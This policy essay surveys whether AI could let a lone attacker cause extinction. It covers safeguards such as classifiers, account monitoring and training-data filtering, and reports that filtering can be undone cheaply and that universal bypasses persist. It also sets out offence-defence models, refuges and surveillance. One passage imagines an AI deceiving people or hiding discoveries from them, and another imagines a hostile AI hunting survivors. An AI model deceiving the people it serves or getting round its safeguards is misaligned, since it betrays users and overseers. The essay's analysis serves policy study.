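Identity checks are one way to help researchers without helping everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity to apply for the less restricted model. Such vetting would exclude most disturbed loners, but might well have admitted a biodefence researcher like Bruce Ivins.

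Companies also monitor accounts. Anthropic keeps all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days to spot attacks that unfold over many requests. It thinks preventing all universal bypasses is probably impossible, and it aims to make any that remain take so much time and resources that it can catch people before they use them widely. Monitoring works best against attackers who need many attempts, and would do little about someone who got the one answer they needed before anyone noticed.

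### Leaving the knowledge out

Classifiers, identity checks and account monitoring depend on the developer running the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model without these safeguards. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that never learn the dangerous material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, after filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. In one version of the filter, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and a small AI model decided which of those to remove. This filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than unfiltered ones and did as well on unrelated subjects.

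O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what had been filtered out of their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but the remaining barrier is low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the filtering with less than $100 of computing. Getting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the fairly harmless collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous data might be much harder to assemble.

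Filtering seems to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text. In their largest models, this reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in AI models of proteins. Restoring the lost ability also cost more in larger models, but only about $80 for the largest one they tested.

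In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute whether the missing information is what made the *Deep Ignorance* models resistant to tampering.

Removing knowledge after training has worked less well. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested several methods on harmless subjects such as geography and a programming language. No method both removed the chosen ability for good and left related skills intact. Proud and Fram conclude that developers can't yet rely on these methods alone to show that an open-weight model is safe.

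A model that never learned a subject can still read about it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Such reading may help less with difficult projects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts search for information better than beginners do, and that the same may be true of AI, though the paper reports no known direct test of this in large models.

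Filtering has a more basic weakness against extinction in particular, because developers can remove only what people have already written. If nobody has discovered a way to cause extinction, there is no text about it to remove, and a sufficiently capable AI might work one out from ordinary physics, chemistry and biology. Developers could remove those subjects too, but the model would then be of little use to most scientists.

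### Why guardrails may not last

Nielsen argues that even good guardrails are unstable, because armies, open-source groups and believers in unrestricted inquiry will want systems without them. He cites Elon Musk's call for a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the universe, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models in early 2025 appeared to have few or no guardrails on dangerous biology.

He also thinks unguarded systems are easier to build. An unguarded system has a simple goal, to "understand reality as deeply as possible," which its developer can check against the world. The developer of a guarded system has to meet that goal and also decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and people disagree and change their minds about that. Developers can also use the techniques for making a model behave safely to make one that behaves less safely.

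Guardrails are extra work, as Nielsen says, but the published costs suggest that they are now fairly cheap. A company that can afford to train a leading model can afford 1 per cent more to run it. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether every developer wants guardrails. Of his examples, an open-source group matters more than an army. The group would make an unrestricted AI available to everyone at once by publishing it, whereas an army would have strong reasons to keep its AI from the public, so that AI would become widely available only if it leaked.

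Amodei worries about companies that value profits over guardrails. Some competitors have classifiers like Anthropic's, but others don't, and he notes that nothing requires a company to keep them. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. If classifiers make up 5 per cent of a company's running costs, the company keeps the whole saving from removing them, while everyone bears the added danger.

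Cheaper classifiers weaken this temptation but don't remove it, because companies also lose customers when they refuse harmless requests. A biologist whose questions keep getting diverted has a good reason to try a more permissive competitor.

Amodei thinks voluntary standards and outside testing may help, but that governments may ultimately have to act. He would have them first require companies to disclose their risks and safeguards, then make more specific rules as the evidence becomes clearer. He thinks the time for such rules on biological weapons may be approaching. He is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but somewhat less so on biological weapons, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

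Amodei mentions two early laws that Anthropic supported, in California and New York, which require large AI developers to be more open about their practices. Both exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, because such companies are unlikely to build the most advanced models. That gap makes sense while only the most advanced models are dangerous, but it would make less sense if training costs fell until a small company could build an AI capable of causing extinction.

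### An AI that declines on its own

Some people who reply to Nielsen think an AI that is capable enough could solve this problem itself. Szilard foresaw the danger of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone produced one, and biologists have warned about mirror bacteria that nobody has made. A superintelligence should be even better at seeing where a line of research leads. If its developers had trained it to care about humanity's survival, it could decline to develop the dangerous technology, no matter who asked or how harmless the request seemed.

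This would be safer than a list of forbidden subjects, because the AI could recognise dangers nobody had thought to list. But people might not like living with it. *Alignment is confinement*, a blog post responding to Nielsen, argues that such an AI would manage human capabilities instead of adding to them. It might hide discoveries from people, or even deceive them so they were less likely to make the discoveries themselves. The post compares this AI to a virtuous state with a monopoly on dangerous power, and adds that people have never agreed on what makes a state virtuous.

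One well-behaved AI does not necessarily make other AIs behave well. If another developer built an equally capable system that did whatever its user wanted, an attacker would use that one. The well-behaved AI would then protect humanity only if it could stop the other system from existing or defeat any attack made with it.

### The weakest system that is capable enough

Guardrails matter more on some systems than on others. An AI that doesn't know enough to help cause extinction isn't extinction-capable, even if it will answer any question. One that does know enough adds to the risk only if someone can get it to help. The table shows ten invented systems, all open to the public.

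| Systems | Extinction-capable without safeguards? | Withholds the capability? | Adds to the risk of extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small models | No | No | No |
| Three leading models | Yes | Yes | No |
| One other model | Yes | No | Yes |

Most of these systems have no guardrails, yet nine of the ten could disappear without changing the risk. Three of the four powerful models have perfect safeguards, but this doesn't cut the risk by three-quarters, because attackers can choose which model to use. If 80 people a year wanted help causing extinction, all 80 could use the fourth.

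This partly answers Nielsen. The existence of unguarded AI doesn't by itself put everyone in danger, and no publicly known AI could cause human extinction today, with or without guardrails. But small models are improving, and if open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by months, guardrails on the leading models alone would protect people for only about that long after the first of them became capable of causing extinction.

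A guarded model can also help produce an unguarded one through distillation. Anthropic has Fable 5 divert requests that look like distillation attempts, partly because it fears someone will release the resulting copy without safeguards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that publishing the weights of some models might enable severe misuse, even with safeguards. Attackers could keep using such a model no matter how well its developer protected the next one.

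## The case that defenders would have the same AI

If attackers can always find an AI that will help them, humanity's survival depends on how everyone else responds. Some people find this reassuring because everyone else would have AI too. A person who tried to kill everybody would face billions of people, along with armies, hospitals and companies that have far more money and computing power than the attacker.

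The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and for years led AI research at Meta, is the best-known defender of this view. In a public debate in 2023, he argued that malicious people with AI don't threaten humanity's survival because the good guys will have better AI. In a post that Muehlhauser reproduces, he suggests that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, people could build a specialised one solely to destroy it. He expects the specialised AI to win if both have similar resources, for the same reason that a $30 toy can beat a person at chess.

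Chess players agree on the game in advance, but an attacker chooses the kind of attack, so defenders might not know which specialised AI to build until the attack began. Destroying the attacker's AI also wouldn't stop a disease the attacker had already released.

LeCun, who is confident in defenders, also supports open models. He told TIME that AI has to be open source for the sake of cultural diversity and democracy. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power in companies with proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else. In a 2026 speech to the United Nations' Open Source Week, he was still arguing that fears about AI are overblown, according to *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026).

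One reader of a 2023 Center for AI Safety newsletter made a similar argument against Bengio. The reader said that a hostile superhuman AI might be able to destroy humanity as it was in 2023, but that by the time such an AI existed, humanity might have superhuman AI too. Another reader replied that the hostile system might arrive before defenders had anything comparable, and that developers would have to keep a defensive AI safe by placing limits on it that the hostile one wouldn't have.

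Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't assume that defenders will come out ahead. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccine development and more secure software. He calls this "d/acc", with the "d" standing for "defensive", among other things. Part of its appeal is political, because people who can protect themselves have less need for a government that controls what everyone does. The proposal resembles what Bostrom calls *differential technological development*, which, by the definition Nielsen quotes, means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks. Buterin mostly emphasizes the speeding up.

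The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also want governments to invest in defence instead of trying to keep AI from spreading. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restriction is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, spreads defences across society. When worms spread through the early internet and caused billions of dollars of damage, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Programs that find flaws far faster than an unaided human have been free to download for years. They have mainly helped defenders, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than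 attackers do.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. That was tolerable because the sites came back. A similar period when attackers were ahead would be much more dangerous if they could kill everyone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) is more cautious, presenting adaptation as a complement to restricting what AI can do, not a replacement for it.

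### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Researchers call the relative ease of attack and defence the *offence-defence balance*. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, cite an older definition based on spending, by which the balance is 3:1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million. They object that this ratio may change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an army can go around the shorter one.

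They apply this idea to *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. In their simplest model, a program has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw at random, on average. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, and neither is more than N, the attacker ends up with an average of

A × (1 − D/N)

zero days. The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

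| Effort by each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Attacker's zero days, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both put more effort into looking for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two rarely find the same ones. Further effort helps the defender, who eventually finds them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, in which the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole front.

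LeCun is probably right that defenders would have far more resources than any one attacker, but the model shows why this might not be enough. Suppose defenders have found nine of the ten flaws, and an attacker with a ninth of their resources finds one at random. The attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw they missed. If 80 attackers each try independently, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99.9 per cent. If the defenders find the tenth flaw too, the chance is zero. Finding every flaw therefore matters more than how large the defenders' advantage in resources is over each attacker.

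The model also somewhat supports the idea that defenders benefit from having the *same* AI. In the model, the two sides search independently, but people who use similar tools will tend to find similar flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this helps the defender. But the model leaves out new flaws. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders can find them, the defenders never reach the bottom of the table.

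In some conflicts, defenders can't cover everything no matter how much they spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship that uses missiles to shoot down other missiles. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each attacking missile, and each interceptor works 90 per cent of the time. On average, one missile gets through if ten are fired, and ten get through if a hundred are fired. In this case, more investment on both sides always favours the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their paper doesn't establish whether defence against a deliberate pandemic is more like finding software flaws or shooting down missiles.

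*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which, even in cybersecurity, a defender can start with an advantage and lose it by investing more. Attackers use their own AI to erode the defences, and each extra unit of offensive AI can erode more when there is more defensive AI.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says it is not very useful to work out which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for a government, but whether humanity would survive if everyone had the means depends on which side would win.

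### Software and disease

Software is the strongest example for LeCun's side, because a company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to every customer within hours, at almost no cost per copy. AI is already good at the first step, finding the flaws. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. AI systems also found flaws that nobody had planted.

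They don't conclude that defenders will win. The same ability to find flaws helps attackers, and in November 2025 an AI developer reported an intrusion in which its models had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers, who can just try again when something fails. A power company can't use an AI tool that sometimes breaks things, and there is no standard way of checking the quality of such tools. Safeguards can make matters worse if they stop an AI from answering a defender's security questions.

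A fix also protects only the people who install it. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and have few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. Many of these businesses have been safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks so cheap that this protection disappears. They also note that companies tend to spend more on security only after an attack.

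Hacking a few thousand badly run businesses wouldn't kill everyone. Weak defenses matter for extinction mainly because Kapoor and Narayanan's list of poorly defended institutions includes hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, all of which people would need to survive some other kind of attack. An attacker who wanted everyone dead also wouldn't care whether a target was profitable to hack.

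In biology, easy copying favors the attacker. A contagious organism spreads by itself, but defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify its cause, design, test and manufacture a vaccine or treatment, and deliver it to billions of people. AI might make the design step much faster, but it would help less with building factories or persuading people to accept an injection.

Better AI may not even solve the design step. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model. They add that when AI in some field gets close to the best possible performance, defenders can no longer count on having a better model than attackers. The outcome then depends on whether the task itself favours attack. This is a serious problem for LeCun's argument, which relies on the good guys having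 superior AI, because that AI could still fail to help enough.

Bengio and colleagues think that improving biosecurity directly can probably reduce biological risks "at least partially", whether or not AI is involved. Their examples include checking orders for synthetic DNA, watching for unusual outbreaks, making indoor air safer, developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and improving laboratory security. They think AI that helps with detection, vaccines and drugs will likely be a key part of the response, because the safeguards on AI systems are so limited. One survey they cite found safeguards on only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools. Defenders can use these tools as freely as attackers can, but somebody still has to organise and pay for the defence.

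### Whether one failure is enough

Persson and Savulescu's reply to Harris applies here too. Defenders have to stop every attempt, because a single success is enough to cause extinction. In the earlier invented example, eight attempts a year would work if nobody interfered. To keep the chance of extinction within ten years below 1 per cent, defenders could let through no more than about one such attempt in 8,000, and few human institutions are that reliable.

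But a defence can combine several unreliable parts. Suppose an attacker has to get past five obstacles, such as a check on materials, a police investigation, early detection of the outbreak, measures to slow its spread, and communities that have cut themselves off. If each obstacle stops 85 per cent of the attempts that reach it, only about one attempt in 13,000 gets past all five. That figure holds only if the obstacles fail independently. If one piece of AI software controlled the first three, a single flaw could disable all three, and about one attempt in 44 would then get past the remaining two.

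The saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once is also misleading about extinction. One bombing is enough to destroy a building, but if RAND is right about dispersal, an attacker who wants to kill everyone has to succeed everywhere. Defenders do have to succeed every time to prevent every death, but they can prevent extinction as long as one large enough group survives.

### Protection that works against many attacks

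Some of the best defences don't require anyone to predict the attack. An air filter removes particles carrying a new virus as well as an old one, without anyone knowing the virus's genetic sequence, and even a cleverer designer could not easily get round a sealed mask. If each person with an airborne disease would infect three others without these measures, and filters and masks prevented 70 per cent of infections, each person would infect 0.9 others on average and the outbreak would shrink. If each person would otherwise infect ten others, the measures would have to prevent more than 90 per cent of infections.

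Filters and masks weaken the objection that attackers choose the kind of attack, but they protect only against things that travel through the air. An attacker who knew people had prepared for airborne diseases might look for another kind of disease, or for something that wasn't a disease.

Refuges could protect people against a wider range of attacks. A refuge is a place, perhaps on an island or underground, where a group could live for years without outside contact, with its own food, air supply and medical staff. It would not protect the billions of people outside, but it could prevent extinction. If ten refuges each held enough people to revive the species, and each had an even chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, the chance of all ten failing would be about one in 1,000.

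Refuges might fail. If people entered one only after an outbreak had begun, some could bring the disease with them, so part of the group would have to live there all the time. An attacker might also join the staff. The long-lasting industrial gases that RAND considered could outlast any refuge's supplies, and a hostile AI that had taken control of the world could look for each refuge in turn. Refuges therefore protect much better against someone who releases a disease and then dies than against an opponent that keeps hunting for survivors.

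### Time to adapt

All these defences take time to build. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available an *adaptation buffer*. It is the period between when the most advanced AI systems first gain a dangerous capability and when almost anyone can get it. During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

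Toner agrees that AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about trying to restrict dangerous capabilities indefinitely. She compares this to controlling uranium in a world where bombs needed less and less of it, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land. She would accept limited delays to allow more time to prepare, and would try to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparations could start sooner. Her suggestions for using that time include stockpiling protective equipment, building capacity to make vaccines quickly, and helping the companies that run power and water systems improve their security.

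The buffer may be short, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Britain began giving people COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was very fast for a vaccine. Fitting better ventilation in most of the world's buildings would take years. So if defenders waited until a model had the dangerous capability, they would probably finish too late. Toner acknowledges that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years.

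In the past, people have usually had enough time to respond to the dangers of new technology. Nielsen points out that violence between people has fallen over the last four centuries, even as technology made individuals more powerful. He credits better institutions and what he calls a *safety loop*. For example, after several de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet aircraft, crashed, sales never recovered. Other manufacturers studied the crashes and built much safer planes.

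The loop works quickly when customers can see the harm and blame the product, and much more slowly when the harm is hidden or falls on everybody. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. Scientists took decades to understand that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and governments then had to agree on a treaty to phase them out. Like the ozone layer, defence against extinction would benefit everyone, but no customer has much reason to pay for it, so companies that sell AI can't be relied on to provide it.

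This history is the best evidence for LeCun's optimism, but a sudden jump in capability could break the loop. If AI made fifty years' worth of discoveries in one year, societies would have only that year to adjust. The loop also works only if people are left alive to study the crash. People can act on a threat they foresee without waiting for a crash, and Nielsen notes that humanity tends to respond better the worse it expects a threat to be. But people would first have to agree that the threat was real, and they disagree about whether superintelligence is a real threat.

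LeCun could reply that the same superintelligence would also speed up defence, and it would, but probably less than attack. Even if an AI designed an attack and a defence at the same time, the attacker might need to make only one copy, while defenders would have to make and distribute enough to protect a large part of the world. A sudden jump in capability therefore favours whichever side has less to build. Refuges are an exception, because people could build them before anyone knew what the attack would be.

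### Vulnerabilities that close

Timing matters so much because the danger may be temporary. Bostrom suggests that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. If so, the chance of extinction depends on how long it stays open. Suppose the annual rate is 0.08 while the means are widely available and the defences are incomplete, and zero afterwards.

| Time between wide availability and complete defences | Chance of extinction |
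|---|---|
| 20 years | 80% |
| 5 years | 33% |
| 1 year | 8% |
| None, because defences come first | 0% |

Real defences would be more likely to reduce the yearly risk of extinction than to eliminate it, but if that risk keeps falling, extinction may never become nearly certain.

If nobody prepares in the meantime, restricting access only postpones the danger. But if defenders needed five years to prepare and used them well, a five-year delay could prevent the danger altogether. Nielsen similarly argues that it matters a great deal whether people invent an effective missile shield before or after many countries have the missiles. Restriction and resilience are each more useful with the other, though they are often presented as rivals.

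Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments would use restriction as an excuse to do nothing else, which would make the damage greater when the restriction eventually failed. They admit that governments have so far done little to build resilience, which requires laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while an order restricting a few AI companies requires only a signature. This is a good reason to doubt that defenders would be ready, even if defence is possible in principle.

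Some vulnerabilities might never close. Against one of Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin, defenders would gain little from having the same AI as attackers, so they would have to stop people from using the recipe.

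## Whether policing could stop the few, and at what price

If no defence works once somebody uses a recipe for ruin, the authorities have to stop every attempt before it succeeds. No government can do that today, which is part of what Bostrom means by the semi-anarchic default condition. He claims that a Type-1 vulnerability would very probably lead to devastation only while that condition lasts, and he considers four ways to prevent it: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing people much more closely, and governing the world as a whole. He expects little from the first two.

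### Restricting technology and changing motives

Stopping technological development altogether would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing things, which Bostrom thinks is unrealistic. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up a few dangerous lines of research is more practical. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for easier access to bomb material. But such restraint mostly delays the danger, and it doesn't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection however far technology advances.

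The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom gives up on restricting technology too quickly. Ćirković wants researchers to map how technologies depend on one another, so that they can find the dangerous ones in advance and leave them alone. They wouldn't have to examine every technology, just as a good mechanic doesn't have to check all of a car's tens of thousands of parts, because they know which ones tend to fail. Mapping might work for dangers that experts can foresee, such as mirror bacteria, but an attacker could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies.

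To make markets reward safety, Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products do, including harm from open-source models they release. Governments could calculate such a tax for ordinary damage, but they couldn't collect one after human extinction, so they would have to tax the risk of extinction instead. Nobody has a good estimate of that risk.

Bostrom thinks changing people's motives is even less promising. If one person can cause a catastrophe, the number of people who want to cause it has to fall to zero, and he can't imagine achieving that without re-engineering human nature worldwide. A smaller reduction would still delay a catastrophe, but in the earlier invented example, extinction within ten years would remain more likely than not even if nine in ten of the people who wanted everyone dead changed their minds.

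Bostrom thinks this approach is more useful while only a few people have the means. If a new technology at first required a particular kind of laboratory, employers could screen applicants more closely for the few years before it became easy enough for everyone else to use.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, although he is discussing destroying cities, a less extreme aim than extinction. To stop them, the police would have to notice anyone who began preparing an attack.

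He illustrates this with an imaginary "High-tech Panopticon". The original panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI analyzes the recordings in real time to identify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches and listens, and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces unless an investigation needs them, and software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of what else a government could do with such a system.

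He calculates that governments could watch everyone for less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. That comes to about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks the system would probably save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

The staffing also looks manageable. If the software wrongly flagged every person once a year and each review took five minutes, about 330,000 full-time officers could handle all the false alarms. Mistakes would matter far more if the authorities acted on predictions. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But suppose the world has 8,000 plotters,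 and a test identifies all of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in every thousand. The authorities would then imprison eight million innocent people, or a thousand for each plotter.

Bostrom writes that the panopticon's effectiveness depends on how long an attack takes, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from things people are allowed to do. Encryption wouldn't help an attacker much, because the tag could record what they typed. But asking an AI to design a weapon might look much like asking it to design a virus for gene therapy. And if an AI agent did the rest within minutes, arresting its user wouldn't stop the attack unless the police could also stop the agent.

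The panopticon would be a computer system, and Amodei thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world. An attacker who broke into the panopticon might switch off the cameras, or use them to find every isolated community and refuge, so that people would no longer be protected by being spread across the planet. The panopticon therefore looks much more useful against someone who has an AI adviser and months of physical work to do than against someone whose AI is as capable as the police's.

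### Why one country couldn't do it alone

Bostrom doesn't think every vulnerability calls for this much surveillance. He distinguishes between dangers posed by individuals, by powerful states, and by large numbers of people who each do a little damage.

| Vulnerability | Example | What it would take, in Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group can devastate civilization (Type-1) | Easy nukes | Extremely effective policing, probably with constant surveillance, and global governance if some states refuse |
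| A few powerful states have strong reasons to attack (Type-2a) | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Global governance. Surveillance at home might even make wars worse |
| Many people each gain by doing slight damage (Type-2b) | Much worse global warming | Global governance. Surveillance only if the damage is hard to see or to reverse |

Using AI to cause extinction belongs in the top row. In the invented example, eight attempts a year would succeed if nobody interfered. Suppose every country adopted a perfect panopticon except one, which had 1 per cent of the world's population and stopped nobody. Successful attempts would average 0.08 a year, giving a 55 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. The chance would be higher if attackers moved to that country.

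Bostrom accepts that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without the necessary controls, including a state that refused because its constitution protected privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. One dominant superpower imposing the controls on everyone else would be enough to satisfy his hypothesis.

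He doubts that countries would agree in time. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and scrapping most of their nuclear weapons would have saved trillions of dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Several spectacular disasters might persuade the public to support such a system, but extinction might come without any earlier disasters.

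### Whether individuals are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that mass destruction is becoming easier. In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that many people in technology say small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, aircraft and computers. He had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

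Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of how deadly weapons are. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally deadly per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. One reader replied that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build.

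Kelly's claim seems too strong, since nobody 2,000 years ago could crash a full airliner. But the lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that lone attackers have been getting steadily deadlier. It is weaker evidence about attackers with AI. If the need for large support teams has kept the deadliest weapons away from individuals, an AI agent that could do the team's work would remove that obstacle, and this change would not show up in past data.

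Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". It is hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an unlikely disaster that more government might cause, and he thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly. He would rather improve governance first, so that it could do more good and less harm. This is sensible but slow, and it would help little if AI made a recipe for ruin available within a few years.

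### Who would be watching

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority control every part of life, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says little about these dangers because they are already well known, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. Hanson objects that someone looking for new advantages of strong government should look just as hard for new disadvantages.

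*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* is a forum post critical of the panopticon. In a discussion of the post, its author conceded that Bostrom presents the danger only as one reason for surveillance, not as a final verdict. Critics, however, often treat the panopticon as his recommendation.

AI may have created some of the new disadvantages that Hanson wanted people to look for. Amodei points out that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. An AI police force might not refuse, and a government could also use AI to read everyone's messages and list all the people who disagree with it, including those who have never said so openly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that reliable lie detection, or AI systems with permanently fixed values, could help regimes solve the problem of keeping their supporters loyal.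 Past tyrannies ended partly because followers deserted or rulers died, but a tyranny run by AI might last as long as its machines keep working.

Democracies face this risk too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and notes that several American police departments have used software to predict crime. The falling costs that would make Bostrom's panopticon affordable would be just as helpful to a government that wanted to watch its opponents.

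Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about who would speak for humanity. They call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritical thinking about security can lead. Governments justify emergency powers by pointing to a threat. A threat such as an approaching army eventually goes away, but a *risk* might not, so emergency measures against it might never end. Hobson and Corry also fear that a powerful group could pursue its own interests by "posing as humanity", and note that people have often used the defence of civilization to justify violence. Even if the danger of extinction is real, this is a reason to ask who would decide that it was serious enough to justify emergency measures, and who could overrule them.

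Policing might also produce more attackers. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade. If surveillance stopped nine out of ten attackers but made ten times as many people want to attack, as many would get through as before.

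A novel is weak evidence, and the real cases don't obviously fit. Kaczynski, Eric Harris and the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo all lived in democracies, though attackers there may get more publicity. Still, Kaczynski hated the control he thought technology gave society over individuals, so a compulsory camera around the neck would plausibly make some people like him angrier.

### The lone destroyer and the tyrant

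Amodei, who fears that someone will eventually use AI to kill millions, says that people should probably worry "substantially more" about its use to seize power. Rees imagined a doomsday machine that millions of people could set off, whereas Amodei's main fear about armies of AI-controlled drones is that a handful of people could operate them without anyone else's cooperation. Among those who might seize power, he worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other countries with large datacentres, and AI companies, including by implication his own.

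If everyone had an AI capable of causing extinction, humanity's survival would depend on its most destructive member, but restricting such AI to a few people may leave everyone else at their mercy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about concentrated and widespread access to AI in general: "Neither pattern is automatically safe".

Under a panopticon, people could keep their powerful AI as long as somebody watched what they did with it. This might stop a lone person from destroying humanity, but it would make tyranny more likely, because whoever controlled the system could see everything that everyone else did, including any plan to resist.

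People could survive a tyrant but not extinction, so there is a strong reason to prefer confinement if the alternative is near-certain extinction. That reason is much weaker if the chance of extinction is small or unknown, as it is today, because surveillance would impose a definite harm to prevent a speculative one. A tyranny that AI made permanent would also be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

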